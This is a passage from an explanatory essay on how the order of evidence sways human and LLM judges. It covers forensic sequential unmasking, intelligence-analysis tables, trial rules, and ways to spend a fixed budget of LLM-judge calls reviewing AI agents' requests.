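People can't judge both orders afresh, so most procedures for them fix one order in advance. *Linear sequential unmasking*, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed for forensic science in 2015, puts the most suggestive information last. A fingerprint examiner who studies a suspect's clear print first may start to see its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the mark and writes down its features before seeing the print. The procedure limits later changes to that analysis and requires the examiner to document them.

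The conclusion still depends on order, but examining the mark first makes the likely error smaller and leaves a record of what changed after the suspect's print appeared. This works because everyone can agree on that order beforehand. The seven facts in Vera's dispute have no such natural order. An overseer reviewing an AI agent's work is closer to the examiner's position, and could inspect the log before reading the agent's own conclusion. As in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, though, a first judgment gives only partial protection.

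Intelligence agencies have taught a different method, the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The order of the rows doesn't change the totals. But the analyst fills in the rows one at a time, and an early impression can affect how they mark later ones.

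Tests of the method have been disappointing. In *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias in an intelligence analysis scenario*, Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction in either bias. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, did help, cutting the error by 61%. If the analysts had read the evidence in different orders, averaging would also have diluted the order effects.

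Checklists could plausibly make verdicts less dependent on arrangement, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) recommended them after experiments suggesting that trial judges often rely on intuition, but did not test whether they reduce the effect of the order of the evidence. A checklist should help a judge who would otherwise overlook a fact, such as Vera's signature. It helps less when the judge remembers the signature but gives it the wrong weight. The order of the items on a checklist may also matter, since the order of the qualities affected the scores when LLM judges graded several on one form.

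Trial procedure mostly fixes the order in which the sides speak. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution replies. Neither side can choose its place, but any advantage of speaking last goes to the prosecution in every trial, much as a sorted file always favours the same kind of evidence. Drawing lots would remove the advantage on average, but chance would then decide some defendants' verdicts. Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word, which avoids that randomness but deliberately favours one side.

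The rules on summaries and visual aids don't prescribe an order for the entries, so they rely on the opponent or the judge to notice a misleading arrangement. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, a party that offers a summary of bulky records must make the originals available to the other side. Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers charts and other aids used only to illustrate. The trial judge weighs such an aid's usefulness against dangers such as unfair prejudice and confusion. The aid is not evidence and normally stays out of the jury room. Access to the originals makes it possible to check the arrangement against them, but the deciding judge had no such access with Singh's frozen records.

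### Spending 600 judgments

Suppose a reviewer has 300 requests from AI agents to decide, a budget of 600 calls to Qwen3.8-27B, and time to read about 20 cases in person. Bounite and Iklassov's results for this judge give the following estimates:

| Procedure | Requests covered | Left for the reviewer | Contradictions with a second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 300, with 300 calls to spare | 0 | 7% |
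| Two random orders that must agree | 300 | 21 | at most 1.8% |
| Majority of three, with a third call only if the first two differ | 290 | almost none | 5% |
| Three random orders that must agree, stopping at the first disagreement | 205 | about 20 | close to 0% |

The 1.8% is an upper limit. If the judge allows a request with probability *q* under a random order, two orders disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Two separate pairs of orders reach opposite decisions with probability 2*q*²(1 − *q*)², which is at most a quarter of the first probability.

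Two orders are the best choice here because they cover every request and flag about as many as the reviewer can read. Requiring three orders to agree would remove a few remaining contradictions but leave 95 requests unexamined. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, two orders would produce different verdicts on 141 of the 300 requests. At $5 per human judgment, the price in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), reading those cases would cost $705 instead of $105, and that money would be better spent on a stronger judge.

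When a judge must choose between two answers and nobody is available to settle ties, extra calls can go to the difficult pairs. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, ask the judge once in each order and stop if there is a winner. If not, they repeat both orders until one answer leads, up to 24 calls. This works because the judges nearly always kept picking the same answer in at least one of the two orders. In the order where the judge's own preference and its position bias favor different answers, the verdict eventually changes on a repeat, which breaks the tie.

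The method matched the accuracy of 24 calls per pair with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls, so 600 calls would cover 64 to 193 pairs instead of 25. Repeating calls would not help with a judge whose answers have no randomness, because it would give the same answer each time.

It may also be possible to find the order-sensitive cases without paying for a second call. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four judges while they read a pair in one order. The classifier was better than a baseline without those activations at predicting which verdicts would flip. Customers of a commercial model can't see its activations, but a cheap judge could perhaps do the screening. Lukassen and colleagues found that models like Clef and ordinary LLM judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts. Nobody has tested whether a reviewer could save money this way.

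A small pilot can show which procedure suits a judge. Feng and colleagues used trial calls to choose between a single call and a vote, then applied the chosen procedure to 120 new items. It was on average 5.9 points more accurate than the other.

If the reviewer only wants an average, such as the share of requests that the judge would allow, most of the budget should go to new requests, each in its own random order, because differences between requests then matter more than differences between readings of one request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found this on exam questions scored without a judge. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned split of the same budget, first across more questions and then across different wordings of the prompt.
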